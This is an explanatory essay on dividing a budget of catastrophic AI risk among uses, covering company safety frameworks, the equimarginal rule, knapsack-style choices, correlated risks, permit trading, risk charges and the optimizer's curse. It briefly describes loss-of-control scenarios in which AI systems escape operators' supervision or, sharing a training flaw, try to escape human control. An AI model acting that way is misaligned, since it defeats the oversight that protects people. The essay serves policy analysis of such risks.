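# Allocating Catastrophic AI Risk to the Uses with the Highest Benefit per Unit of Risk

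## What it means to give catastrophic AI risk to the most beneficial uses

Catastrophic AI risk is the probability, over a stated period, that artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause harm on the scale of mass death or lasting global damage. One route is misuse. For example, a terrorist group without trained biologists could get the expertise it needs from an AI model and build a biological weapon. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) classify lowered barriers of this sort as an intolerable risk in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Another route is loss of control, in which nobody intends the harm. An AI system acting on its own escapes its operators' supervision and does large-scale damage while pursuing an aim they never meant it to have.

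As long as companies build and release powerful models, the probability of catastrophe stays above zero, and somebody decides, openly or not, how much of that risk to accept and for what benefits. One approach is to fix the total risk and allocate it to the uses of AI that yield the most expected benefit per unit of risk. Developers might then be allowed to take a risk with a model that speeds up vaccine research that they could not take with a model that writes advertisements.

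AI companies set different thresholds for how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both definitions appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies. A draft US bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so the lower thresholds include events much smaller than a global disaster. Risk also depends on probability, and Stelling and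 colleagues point out that OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what probability of such harm the company would accept.

### From a tolerance to a budget

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity can't be quantified, they would accept a scenario with a probability attached, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

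Older industries have had such numbers for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Some regulators lower the allowed probability of an accident faster than its death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred, so the limit is a hundred times lower for ten times the deaths. A unit of risk is therefore not the same thing everywhere, and anyone who wants to trade one risk against another must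 first decide how much worse a very large disaster is than many small ones.

A risk budget is the total catastrophic risk to be tolerated over a period, treated as a quantity that someone can divide. American rocket launches are a small-scale example. Regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they moved to one limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. The total hardly changed, but operators can now take risk where it brings the most benefit. For example, an operator whose rocket releases almost no toxic gas can accept somewhat more risk from debris.

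Campos and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, apply this idea to AI. They propose that developers may take on risk up to the tolerance and divide it among the capabilities they want their models to have. For example, better coding ability introduces scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattack, so a company that wants a strong coding model might allocate a larger share of that risk to cyber misuse. Experts should guide the division by considering the expected benefits of each capability, strategic priorities and the model's intended focus. Because benefit is only one of these considerations, a strict rule that always favours the best ratio of benefit to risk would go further than their proposal.

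The proposal ties the risk budget to things a company can measure, so that the budget limits what the company does. In a hypothetical example, once a model solves 60% of the tasks on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must put a certain level of security around it. That security is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the risk tolerance, the test score and the safeguard determine the third. Developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so they would allocate the budget mainly by choosing which abilities to build.

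The weak point is converting a test score into a probability, which Campos and colleagues concede current practice struggles to do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) addresses this problem by breaking cyberattacks into steps and modeling each step with and without a language model helping the attacker, partly to help set risk thresholds.

The proposal also leaves unclear whose budget is being divided. The tolerance belongs to society and covers all AI systems together, yet the developer in the example divides a budget of its own. If ten developers each used a full 1% yearly tolerance, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6% a year. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical framework for monitoring AI risk, works on a still smaller scale, splitting a budget among the datasets, hardware and models of one system. It warns that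 a system can stay within its total budget while one component exceeds its limit, because other components use less than theirs. This warning also applies at larger scales.

A risk budget for society would have to cover every developer. A risk allowance is the part of that budget given to one developer, model or use, and the hard question is how large each allowance should be.

### Risk acceptance in 2026

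At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set out the point at which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable. Most developers have since produced capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI designates some models as "High capability", Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 OpenAI activated the safeguards for its "High" level for the first time, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models had reached that level.

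*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) confirms that acceptance criteria for the most advanced models are usually capability thresholds. It explains that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the surrounding conditions, such as how many people are trying to build a weapon and what other obstacles they face. Two companies could therefore adopt the same threshold and run quite different risks. Capability levels also can't be summed, so there is no way to add a "High" in biology to a "High" in hacking and compare the total with a risk budget.

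The companies have a reason for relying on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues favour explicit risk thresholds in principle, but in 2024 they advised developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is much more reliable than estimating the chance of a disaster. They still wanted developers to use an explicit risk threshold to help decide where to set the capability threshold. Company policies mostly lack such a risk threshold. In the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, no company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity, and none documented how it set that tolerance.

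Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers tend to judge each risk separately, and that the criteria for accepting a model's overall risk are often missing or implicit. Methods for choosing among options with both harms and benefits, the best known of which is cost-benefit analysis, remain largely untested for frontier AI, though Meta's and Anthropic's policies make some mention of weighing benefits. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits the task, because it handles deep uncertainty poorly, as well as harms that are hard to price. If they are right, lack of practice is not the only obstacle to allocating risk by benefit, because calculating a benefit-to-risk ratio requires putting numbers on those same uncertainties and harms.

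No body currently sets a global budget for catastrophic AI risk or divides one among developers. The United States relies on self-regulation. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment that centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, several leading developers agreed to ten principles drawn up in Britain (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found that AI companies say they would support emergency pauses, but that what would trigger a pause and who would adjudicate are undefined.

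There may also be no acceptable risk left to allocate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks. Even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all of them. These are opinions and could be badly wrong. But if a society accepted them and wanted a risk tolerance anywhere near aviation's, the estimated risk would exceed its limit before it approved any uses.

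### A ceiling, a test and a ranking

Discussions of acceptable risk often conflate three rules that lead to different decisions. A ceiling limits the amount of risk. A test permits a use only if its benefits exceed its risks. A ranking puts the use with the highest ratio of benefit to risk first.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly risk of 10 in a million of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. Three developers apply. A drug-design model would add 4 in a million to the risk and bring benefits of $12 billion a year. A coding model would add 6 in a million and bring the same benefits. A companion chatbot would add 8 in a million and bring benefits of $8 billion a year.

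Each use alone fits under the ceiling. Each passes the test with ease too, since the expected yearly harm is $0.4 billion for the drug model, $0.6 billion for the coding model and $0.8 billion for the chatbot. Together, though, they add 18 in a million, and the regulator has only 10 to give. The ranking settles it. The drug model yields $3 billion per millionth of risk, the coding model $2 billion and the chatbot $1 billion, so the drug and coding models use up the budget and the chatbot gets nothing, even though its benefits are ten times its expected harm. (When allowances can be of any size, the ranking gives way to the equimarginal rule, under which the last unit of risk yields the same benefit in every use that receives any.)

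A regulator who applied only the test, one case at a time, would have approved all three without noticing their total risk. A ranking doesn't set a point at which to stop approving uses unless it is combined with a ceiling, and if every use is bad, a ranking without the test still puts one of them first. A regulator who wants to give risk to the most beneficial uses therefore needs the ranking plus the test, the ceiling, or both.

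Benefits also affect where the risk limit is set. Regulators in other industries are often advised to ignore benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues read this as advice for applying a limit. They argue that whoever sets the limit should take benefits into account, and may accept a higher limit for an activity that does more good.

### Four difficulties for the ranking

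Measuring benefit is hard even in established industries. Maritime regulators have tried something close to a benefit-to-risk ratio by setting a target for how much benefit society must receive to outweigh the risk of one death. They borrowed the figure from aviation and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. Ranking AI uses by revenue would favour those that sell best, and Koessler and colleagues note that a fundamental scientific advance may never show up in the revenue of the company whose model made it possible.

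Errors in the estimates hurt a ranking more than they hurt a ceiling. If a risk estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low, the ratio of benefit to risk can vary a hundredfold, even if the benefit figure is exact. A regulator can protect a ceiling with a safety margin, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The same margin can't correct a bad ranking, because doubling every risk estimate leaves the order unchanged. The top-ranked use is also likely to be there partly because its risk was underestimated or its benefit overestimated.

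The companies with the best information for estimating risks and benefits also have the most to gain from the results. Koessler and colleagues warn that explicit risk limits give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates, and that the subjectivity of the process lets them do so. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask different ones about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. These precautions cover only the risk estimates, but ranking uses by benefit per unit of risk would let companies inflate their benefit estimates too.

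Even with perfect estimates, a ratio of total benefit to total risk would not show who benefits and who bears the risk. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that vulnerability is spread across users, affected outsiders and nearly every sector they considered, while they placed primary responsibility for most risks on developers and governing bodies. Much of the danger is third-party risk, which falls on people who neither take part in an activity nor consent to it. Other industries can roughly identify these people. American nuclear regulators look at the population within 50 miles of a power plant, and US gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals or prisons. But AI companies provide their services globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system, so the people at risk from a model may live in countries where nobody uses it.

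## Dividing one risk budget among AI uses: a worked example

Hermann Heinrich Gossen set out the general form of the equimarginal rule in an 1854 book that few people read. William Stanley Jevons arrived at the same idea independently, and gave a section of *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) to distributing a commodity among different uses. He later acknowledged that Gossen had the idea first.

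Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), explained the idea with a housewife who has a limited amount of yarn to knit into socks and vests. If the last bundle she knitted into vests would have done more good as socks, she has made too many vests. She has divided the yarn correctly when the last bundle does equal good in both. More generally, Marshall wrote, a person with a thing that has several uses will distribute it so that "it has the same marginal utility in all", where marginal utility is the good that the last unit does. In the AI case, units of catastrophic risk take the place of the yarn.

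Governments already use the rule to control pollution. The cheapest way to meet a limit on total emissions is for every plant to cut back until the last ton removed costs the same at each. Tradable permits are meant to achieve this by letting plants where cuts are expensive pay plants where they are cheap to make them instead. The best-known case is the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to halve power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions from their 1980 level.

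Trading saved money, but it didn't bring the full gain that the theory promises. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) compared the costs of 761 coal-fired generating units in 2002 with the estimated costs of a uniform emissions standard that would have allowed the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million that year, in 1995 dollars. They consider this a lower bound, but earlier studies had forecast yearly savings of $784 million to $1.92 billion once the program was fully running. Research on the program's first phase had found that the cost of cutting the last ton still differed between plants. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins attribute a substantial part of the program's cost-effectiveness to an earlier deregulation of the railroads.

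### Deriving the rule

Suppose a regulator divides a risk budget of R units among several uses of AI. Use i receives an allowance of rᵢ and yields a benefit of Bᵢ(rᵢ). The regulator wants to choose allowances that add up to R and maximize the sum of the Bᵢ(rᵢ).

The standard method is to write the problem as one expression, ΣBᵢ(rᵢ) − λ(Σrᵢ − R), and set its derivative with respect to each allowance to zero. For every use that receives any risk, this gives

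Bᵢ′(rᵢ) = λ.

The left side is the marginal benefit of risk, which is the extra benefit from a slightly larger allowance. The right side, λ, is the same for every use. A use whose first unit of risk would yield less than λ gets no allowance. This follows from Marshall's reasoning that if one use would gain more from an extra unit than another would lose by giving it up, moving the unit would raise the total benefit, so the original division wasn't the best one.

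The number λ is the shadow price of risk, the additional benefit that one more unit of risk budget would make possible. It's also the benefit society gives up if it chooses to be more cautious and makes the budget one unit smaller.

This example uses the same drug-design model, coding model and companion chatbot, but their allowances can be any size. The budget is 14 units. The benefits are 3, 2 and 1 times the square root of the allowance, so each use must take four times the risk to double its benefit. The marginal benefits are 3/(2√r) for the drug model, 1/√r for the coding model and 1/(2√r) for the chatbot. Setting all three equal to λ makes the allowances proportional to 9, 4 and 1. These numbers add up to 14, so the allowances are 9, 4 and 1 units, and λ is 0.5.

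| Division of the 14 units | Drug model's benefit | Coding model's benefit | Chatbot's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4 and 1 units | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Equal thirds | 6.48 | 4.32 | 2.16 | 12.96 |
| All to the drug model | 11.22 | 0 | 0 | 11.22 |

A fifteenth unit of budget, divided by the same rule, would raise the total by about 0.49, close to the shadow price of 0.5.

The worst of these three divisions gives the whole budget to the drug model. That model ranks first when each use gets one unit of risk, because the benefit-to-risk ratios are then 3 for the drug model, 2 for the coding model and 1 for the chatbot. But the drug model's fourteenth unit adds only 0.41, while the same unit would add 2 as the coding model's first or 1 as the chatbot's first. In the best division, all three uses have the same overall ratio (9/9, 4/4 and 1/1). A use's ratio depends on how much risk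 it already has, so "highest benefit per unit of risk" has to mean the highest benefit from the next unit.

Some uses should still get none of the risk budget. If the chatbot instead yielded a constant benefit of 0.4 per unit of risk, the whole budget should go to the other two models, because even the last unit given to them would yield 0.48.

AI companies can adjust allowances in practice. For example, a company might offer a biology model first to a few vetted laboratories, then to all paying customers, and finally as a free download. Each step adds users and risk. The laboratories probably account for much of the medical benefit, so the model's overall ratio of benefit to risk could look excellent even if the free download added too little benefit to justify its risk. A regulator should therefore assess the benefit and risk that each step adds.

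The rule also works only if returns diminish. Suppose two uses share 10 units of risk, and each yields a benefit equal to the square of its allowance. Marginal benefits are equal when each use gets 5 units, but that division yields a total of 50, the lowest possible, while giving all 10 units to either use yields 100. Returns could increase in roughly this way if a model is of little use until it reaches a high level of ability. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, derives the same rule for dividing a budget of revenue at risk but does not recommend it, because the paper's measure of cost violates the rule's assumptions.

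### Projects that come whole or not at all

Sometimes a regulator can't approve part of a project, because a company will either train a certain model or not. Suppose the risk budget is 10 units. Project A would bring a benefit of 72 for 6 units of risk, and projects B and C would each bring 50 for 5 units. A has the highest benefit per unit of risk, 12 compared with 10 for B and C. But approving A leaves only 4 units, which isn't enough for either of the others, so the total benefit is 72. Approving B and C instead would use the whole budget and bring a benefit of 100.

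Mathematicians know this as the knapsack problem. Monaci, Pike-Burke and Santini describe it in *Exact algorithms for the 0–1 Time-bomb Knapsack Problem* as choosing items, each with a profit and a weight, to get the most profit into a knapsack of limited capacity. Here the weight is risk. No known method solves every large case quickly, but a computer can easily check every combination of a dozen AI projects. A regulator with good estimates of each project's benefit and risk therefore doesn't need to rely on the ranking.

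If projects were divisible, the ranking would work. The regulator would approve A and give the remaining 4 units to B, for a total benefit of 72 + 40 = 112. At most one project would receive a partial allowance. Ranking whole projects can leave part of the budget unused, but this matters little when each project is small compared with the total. It matters more in frontier AI, where a few very large projects could each take up much of the budget. In an extreme case, a project with a benefit of 12 for 1 unit of risk outranks one with a benefit of 100 for 10 units, and approving it leaves too little budget for the larger project. Releasing a model in stages is one way to avoid this, because it splits one large project into several smaller ones.

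### When one catastrophe destroys everything

In the examples so far, the drug model's benefits arrive even if the chatbot causes a disaster. That assumption is reasonable for a disaster that kills a thousand people, but one that destroyed civilisation would also destroy the benefits of every other use.

Monaci and colleagues study this case where the stakes are lower. In their "time-bomb" version of the knapsack problem, each item has some probability of exploding, and one explosion destroys everything packed. Their examples are a vehicle carrying lithium-ion batteries that can catch fire and a server on which one vulnerable application lets an attacker take over all the others. The expected profit is the packed items' total profit multiplied by the probability that none of them explodes.

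The same reasoning gives a test for adding one more AI project. Let V be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, including the benefits of the uses already approved. The new project has benefit b and an independent probability p of causing the catastrophe. Without the project, society has V. With it, society has V + b, but only with probability 1 − p. (Other dangers reduce both sides by the same factor, so they cancel.) The project is worth adding only if (V + b)(1 − p) > V, which rearranges to

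b(1 − p)/p > V.

When p is tiny, the left side is almost exactly the benefit-to-risk ratio. The ratio therefore has to exceed the value of everything at stake, not only the ratios of rival projects.

Whether a use passes depends heavily on what V includes. In the earlier example with dollar figures, the drug model brought $12 billion a year for a risk of 4 in a million, which makes b(1 − p)/p about $3,000 trillion. The figure was $2,000 trillion for the coding model and $1,000 trillion for the chatbot. If V is one year of world output, roughly $100 trillion, all three pass. If V is 25 years of output, only the drug model passes, and at 50 years none does. Whether V should also include the lives of future generations is an ethical question, and including them could raise V enormously.

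Each approval also makes the next one harder to justify, because V includes the benefits of earlier projects. If identical projects are worth 1 each, each has a 10% chance of destroying them all, and nothing else of value is at stake, then the left side of the test is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The first nine projects raise the expected total, the tenth leaves it unchanged, and the eleventh lowers it, so the test limits approvals without a preset ceiling.

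As V grows without limit, no ordinary benefit can justify any added risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed a similar rule, "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. The paper offered it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims than preventing such a disaster. A regulator following Maxipok would approve only uses that leave the total risk unchanged or reduce it, so it wouldn't divide a risk budget among beneficial uses.

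### Risks that depend on each other

Adding up the risks of separate projects can overstate the total risk but can't understate it. This follows from Boole's inequality, which Monaci and colleagues also rely on. Under this inequality, the chance of at least one of several events can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The overstatement is negligible for small, independent risks but can be very large for risks with a common cause.

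Suppose ten companies train their models in the same way, and there is a 1% chance that the method has a flaw that would make every one of the models try to escape human control. The separate risks add up to 10%, but the total risk is only 1% because the models share the flaw. Banning one model would not reduce that risk, because the other nine would still cause the catastrophe. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds no risk. A regulator who accepted this argument from all ten would approve a 1% risk but count it as zero. The solution is to treat the ten models as one project and weigh their combined benefits against the shared 1%.

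Two models can also pose more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. One might be able to design a pathogen but not make it, while another can run laboratory robots but lacks knowledge of virology. Each might be nearly harmless on its own, so tests of single models would miss most of the danger. *CENTRY*, the framework that splits a budget among one system's parts, treats the total risk as only approximately the sum of the parts' risks. It doesn't assume the parts are independent, and it counts any interaction between them in their own ratings. Doing the same among rival companies would require deciding whose allowance to reduce for the risk that two models create together.

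The equimarginal rule still holds in a more general form. Let each use have an activity level aᵢ, such as its number of users, and let the total risk be P(a₁, a₂, …). At the best division, the extra benefit from a little more activity, divided by the extra total risk it causes, is the same for every use. But that extra risk now also depends on the activity levels of the other uses. If a rival releases a model that combines dangerously with an existing one, the existing model's marginal risk rises even though its developer has changed nothing. A regulator therefore has to revise the allowances as other uses change.

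### Uses that lower the total risk

Some AI systems should make a catastrophe less likely, such as those that find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, or that monitor other AI systems for signs of sabotage. The benefit-to-risk ratio is meaningless for these uses. A model with a benefit of 10 that removes 1 unit of risk has a ratio of −10. Doubling its benefit would lower the ratio to −20 and move the model down the ranking.

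A regulator can avoid the problem with division by scoring each use as its benefit minus its risk multiplied by the shadow price, or b − λr. At the earlier shadow price of 0.5, the model that removes 1 unit of risk scores 10.5, which is its benefit of 10 plus 0.5 for the risk it removes. Even a use with no direct benefit is worth funding if it removes enough risk for its cost. Society can decide separately whether to let other developers add back the risk that was removed or to keep the total lower.

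Favouring such uses is called differential technology development, an idea that goes back to Bostrom. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes it as changing the order in which technologies arrive so that those that reduce a danger come before those that create it. For example, if vaccines had existed before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. Sandberg lists three kinds of technology to speed up. Safety technologies make another technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect against attack or accident, and substitutes do the same job with less danger. Sandberg prefers speeding up these technologies over relying on bans, because he found no ban in history that was completely effective.

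The strategy requires someone to predict what a technology will do and to have some influence over when it arrives. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) concludes that both are sometimes possible. Prediction is especially hard in AI because the same ability can often both reduce and increase risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities may also help attackers find them, and cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity. Automating AI research might speed up both safety work and the development of dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may gain less because its progress is harder to measure.

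Ratios work very badly under this uncertainty. If a security tool with a benefit of 10 might add 2 units of risk or remove 2, its ratio could be 5, −5 or, if the change in risk is close to zero, almost any large number. Its score by subtraction lies between 9 and 11, so the regulator can approve it without knowing whether it adds or removes risk. But the uncertainty matters when the stakes are high. If V is 25 years of world output, a one-in-a-million change in risk is worth $2.5 billion, and a tool with a smaller benefit than that could be very good or very bad depending on which side it helps more.

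Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model of a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger AI and safety research. Extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Gan compares them by how much risk the shift removes for each unit of service that customers lose, which is the inverse of the benefit-to-risk ratio. At the start, the company gives 50% of its computing power to developing stronger AI, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. Taking the extra computing power from customers, most of it early on, cuts that chance to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the period. If the initial chance is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%.

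As Gan says, these figures follow from assumptions about a hypothetical scenario and aren't estimates of the actual danger. The timing result is more general. Safety research lowers the danger at every later date, so research done early protects more of what follows. A regulator who scored each use only by the risk it causes or removes this year would undervalue safety research. Whether customers or capability research is the better source of computing power for it depends on how much customers would get once capability research was finished. In the main version, customers are the better source if their share would then exceed 63.5%, and otherwise capability research should contribute too. Gan notes that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the better source.

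### Ranking, trading or charging

A regulator could apply the equimarginal rule directly by estimating every use's benefit and risk and assigning the allowances. This approach requires the most knowledge, and in the worked example the regulator would have to learn all three benefit curves from the companies. Gossen, who first set out the principle, was also among the first to doubt that a central authority could run an economy, arguing that distributing work and rewards was far beyond the powers of individual people. Dividing risk among a few dozen AI models is a much smaller task, and step-by-step models of attacks can help estimate the risks, but not the benefits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes using these attack models to find the bottlenecks in an attack, where defences would do the most good.

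With tradable allowances, the regulator doesn't need to know the benefit curve of each use. It fixes the total risk, hands out allowances and lets developers buy and sell them. If each developer in the worked example started with a third of the 14 units, the chatbot's developer would sell 3.67 units and the coding model's developer 0.67, both to the drug model's developer. The price would settle at the shadow price of 0.5, leaving the drug model's developer with 9 units, the coding model's with 4 and the chatbot's with 1.

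A market would still need to measure each developer's risk, which is the main obstacle for AI. Instruments at power plants record the sulphur dioxide leaving the chimney, but no instrument records a probability of catastrophe, so a market would probably have to trade something measurable instead. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which aims to make AI more efficient and doesn't address catastrophe, discusses taxing data centres' electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company performs. None of these tracks catastrophic risk closely, because a small model trained on virology data could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

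The Acid Rain Program shows how trading can increase harm when the traded unit isn't the harm itself. One ton of sulphur dioxide counted the same everywhere, but a ton does more damage where more people breathe it. Trading moved emissions from thinly populated western areas to the Midwest and East. Chan and colleagues estimate that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than if each plant had kept to its own permits, an increase of just under 2%. They warn against subtracting the $200 million saving from this figure, because the two cover different sets of plants. If AI developers traded allowances measured in calculations, the allowances could likewise end up with whichever company did the most dangerous things with each calculation.

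An AI market would also have few traders. The Acid Rain Program covered more than a thousand coal-fired units in 2002, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a rich one could buy up allowances to keep its rivals out. A market can also collapse. Schmalensee and Stavins report that the sulphur dioxide market collapsed because of court decisions and the regulations that followed them.

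The third option is to charge for risk. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose this for scientific research that could endanger the public. Someone estimates the expected harm from a project in money and adds it to the project's cost, and the funder decides as usual whether the science is worth the full price. They argue that the risks are easier to estimate than the benefits. A laboratory accident has to pass through a series of steps, and analysts can put rough probabilities on each, but nobody can list the possible results of research that hasn't happened yet.

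Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to set the charge. The first is to make laboratories liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to estimate the risk correctly and to offer lower premiums for safer equipment. But a global pandemic could bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, so the law would have to cap the liability. Premiums would then not reflect the worst outcomes, which are the ones a catastrophic risk budget exists to limit. The second is for a public body to estimate the risk and collect the charge in advance. This works even when no one could prove in court who caused the harm, as when a terrorist uses published findings. But the estimate would be exposed to political pressure, and the public body would lack an insurer's financial reason to get it right.

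A regulator could also enforce the survival condition by charging developers pV/(1 − p) for each project. A developer would then go ahead only if the project's benefit b exceeded the charge, which is equivalent to the survival condition. The regulator would need to know p and V but not b.

A charge on risk can't guarantee a particular total. In the worked example, a charge of 0.5 per unit leads the three developers to take exactly 14 units of risk. If the regulator misjudged the benefits and set the charge at 0.4, which is 20% too low, the developers would take almost 22 units, or 56% more. With tradable allowances, the same misjudgment would change the price and leave the total at 14. This is a strong argument for limiting the quantity of risk if a society has decided on a firm ceiling, provided someone can measure that quantity.

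Developers might also disagree with the regulator about the danger, and Gan cites research showing that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about risk differ. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers taxes on several harms from AI, including systemic risks from rapid frontier development. It lists further problems such as measurement, lost innovation and activity moving elsewhere. Relocation is especially serious for catastrophic risk, because a developer that moves abroad to escape the tax can still endanger the country it left.

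Trading and charging both rely on developers to judge the benefits, and a developer's willingness to pay reflects its expected profit. Marshall observed that people usually pay less for a thing than the most they would be willing to pay, so even a product's buyers gain more than its revenue shows. People who never buy it may also gain, especially from scientific advances. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a developer selling a minor convenience to rich customers can outbid one selling a treatment to poor customers. Farquhar and colleagues' proposal avoids much of this problem because scientific reviewers who don't profit from the project judge its merits, whereas an AI company deciding whether to pay a risk charge has no such reviewers.

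The loss can cancel the advantage of trading. Suppose the coding model is mainly a tool for basic science, and its developer captures only a tenth of the benefit, while the other two developers capture all of theirs. If each developer bids according to the benefit it captures, the coding model's developer would get about 0.06 units instead of 4. The total benefit would fall from 14 to 12.28, less than the 12.96 from giving each use a third of the budget. A public fund could bid on behalf of such uses, but it would have to estimate their benefits, and avoiding that was the main attraction of trading.

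## The optimizer's curse: why the top-ranked AI use tends to disappoint

In the worked examples so far, each use's benefit and risk were known. A real regulator would have only estimates, and choosing the use with the best estimate introduces a further error. Smith and Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. They called this the optimizer's curse.

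### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a regulator evaluates ten AI uses that all have the same true benefit-to-risk ratio, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Whichever use ranks first does so by luck, and its estimate is too high unless all ten estimates are too low, which would happen about once in a thousand rankings.

Estimates of this kind are often off by a multiple, so it helps to work with their natural logarithms. If the error in the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. Smith and Winkler calculated that the highest of ten such estimates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. Since e^1.54 is about 4.7, the top-ranked use typically looks about 4.7 times better than it is.

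The effect grows with the number of candidates. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce Smith and Winkler's figures for the average overestimate, which is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. A regulator who considers more uses may find a better one, but should trust the estimate for the top-ranked use less. Errors in estimates of catastrophic risk may be much larger than in this example. If only two-thirds of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the truth, the top-ranked of ten uses would typically look about 35 times better than it is.

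Ben-Haim gives a short proof that works for any set of unbiased estimates. Call the chosen use C and the truly best use B. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, because the regulator chose C. C's true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best. It follows that

estimate of C − true value of C ≥ estimate of B − true value of B.

The choice of B doesn't depend on the estimates, so the right side averages zero. The left side, the regulator's disappointment, must therefore average at least zero.

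The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gap between neighbouring options equals one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When the gap is twice as large, these figures are 92% and 0.21. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) raised the two overestimates from 0.22 and 0.05 after a consultant noticed a mistake in the original simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than they first thought.

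Shared errors also weaken the optimizer's curse, because an error that affects every estimate equally doesn't favor any one use. For example, the risk estimates for all biology models might rest on one assumption about how hard it is to grow a virus. If that assumption is wrong, the ranking of those models could still be correct, but every risk estimate would be wrong in the same direction, so the regulator could exceed the risk ceiling.

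Economists already knew of a similar effect in auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases because the winning bidder was usually the one that had overestimated the amount of oil. Thaler (1988) explains that this "winner's curse" can arise even when the bidders' estimates average out to the true value. The optimizer's curse differs in that one decision-maker estimates many things, rather than many bidders estimating the same thing. An auction winner also bears the loss from its own mistake, but a regulator's mistake harms other people, including those who would have benefited from the uses it rejected and everyone exposed to a risk that brought less benefit than expected.

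### Correcting the estimates

A sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend a similar adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The regulator starts with a prior, its belief about how good such uses usually are before it sees the estimate for a particular use. It then applies shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average of comparable uses and moves noisier estimates further.

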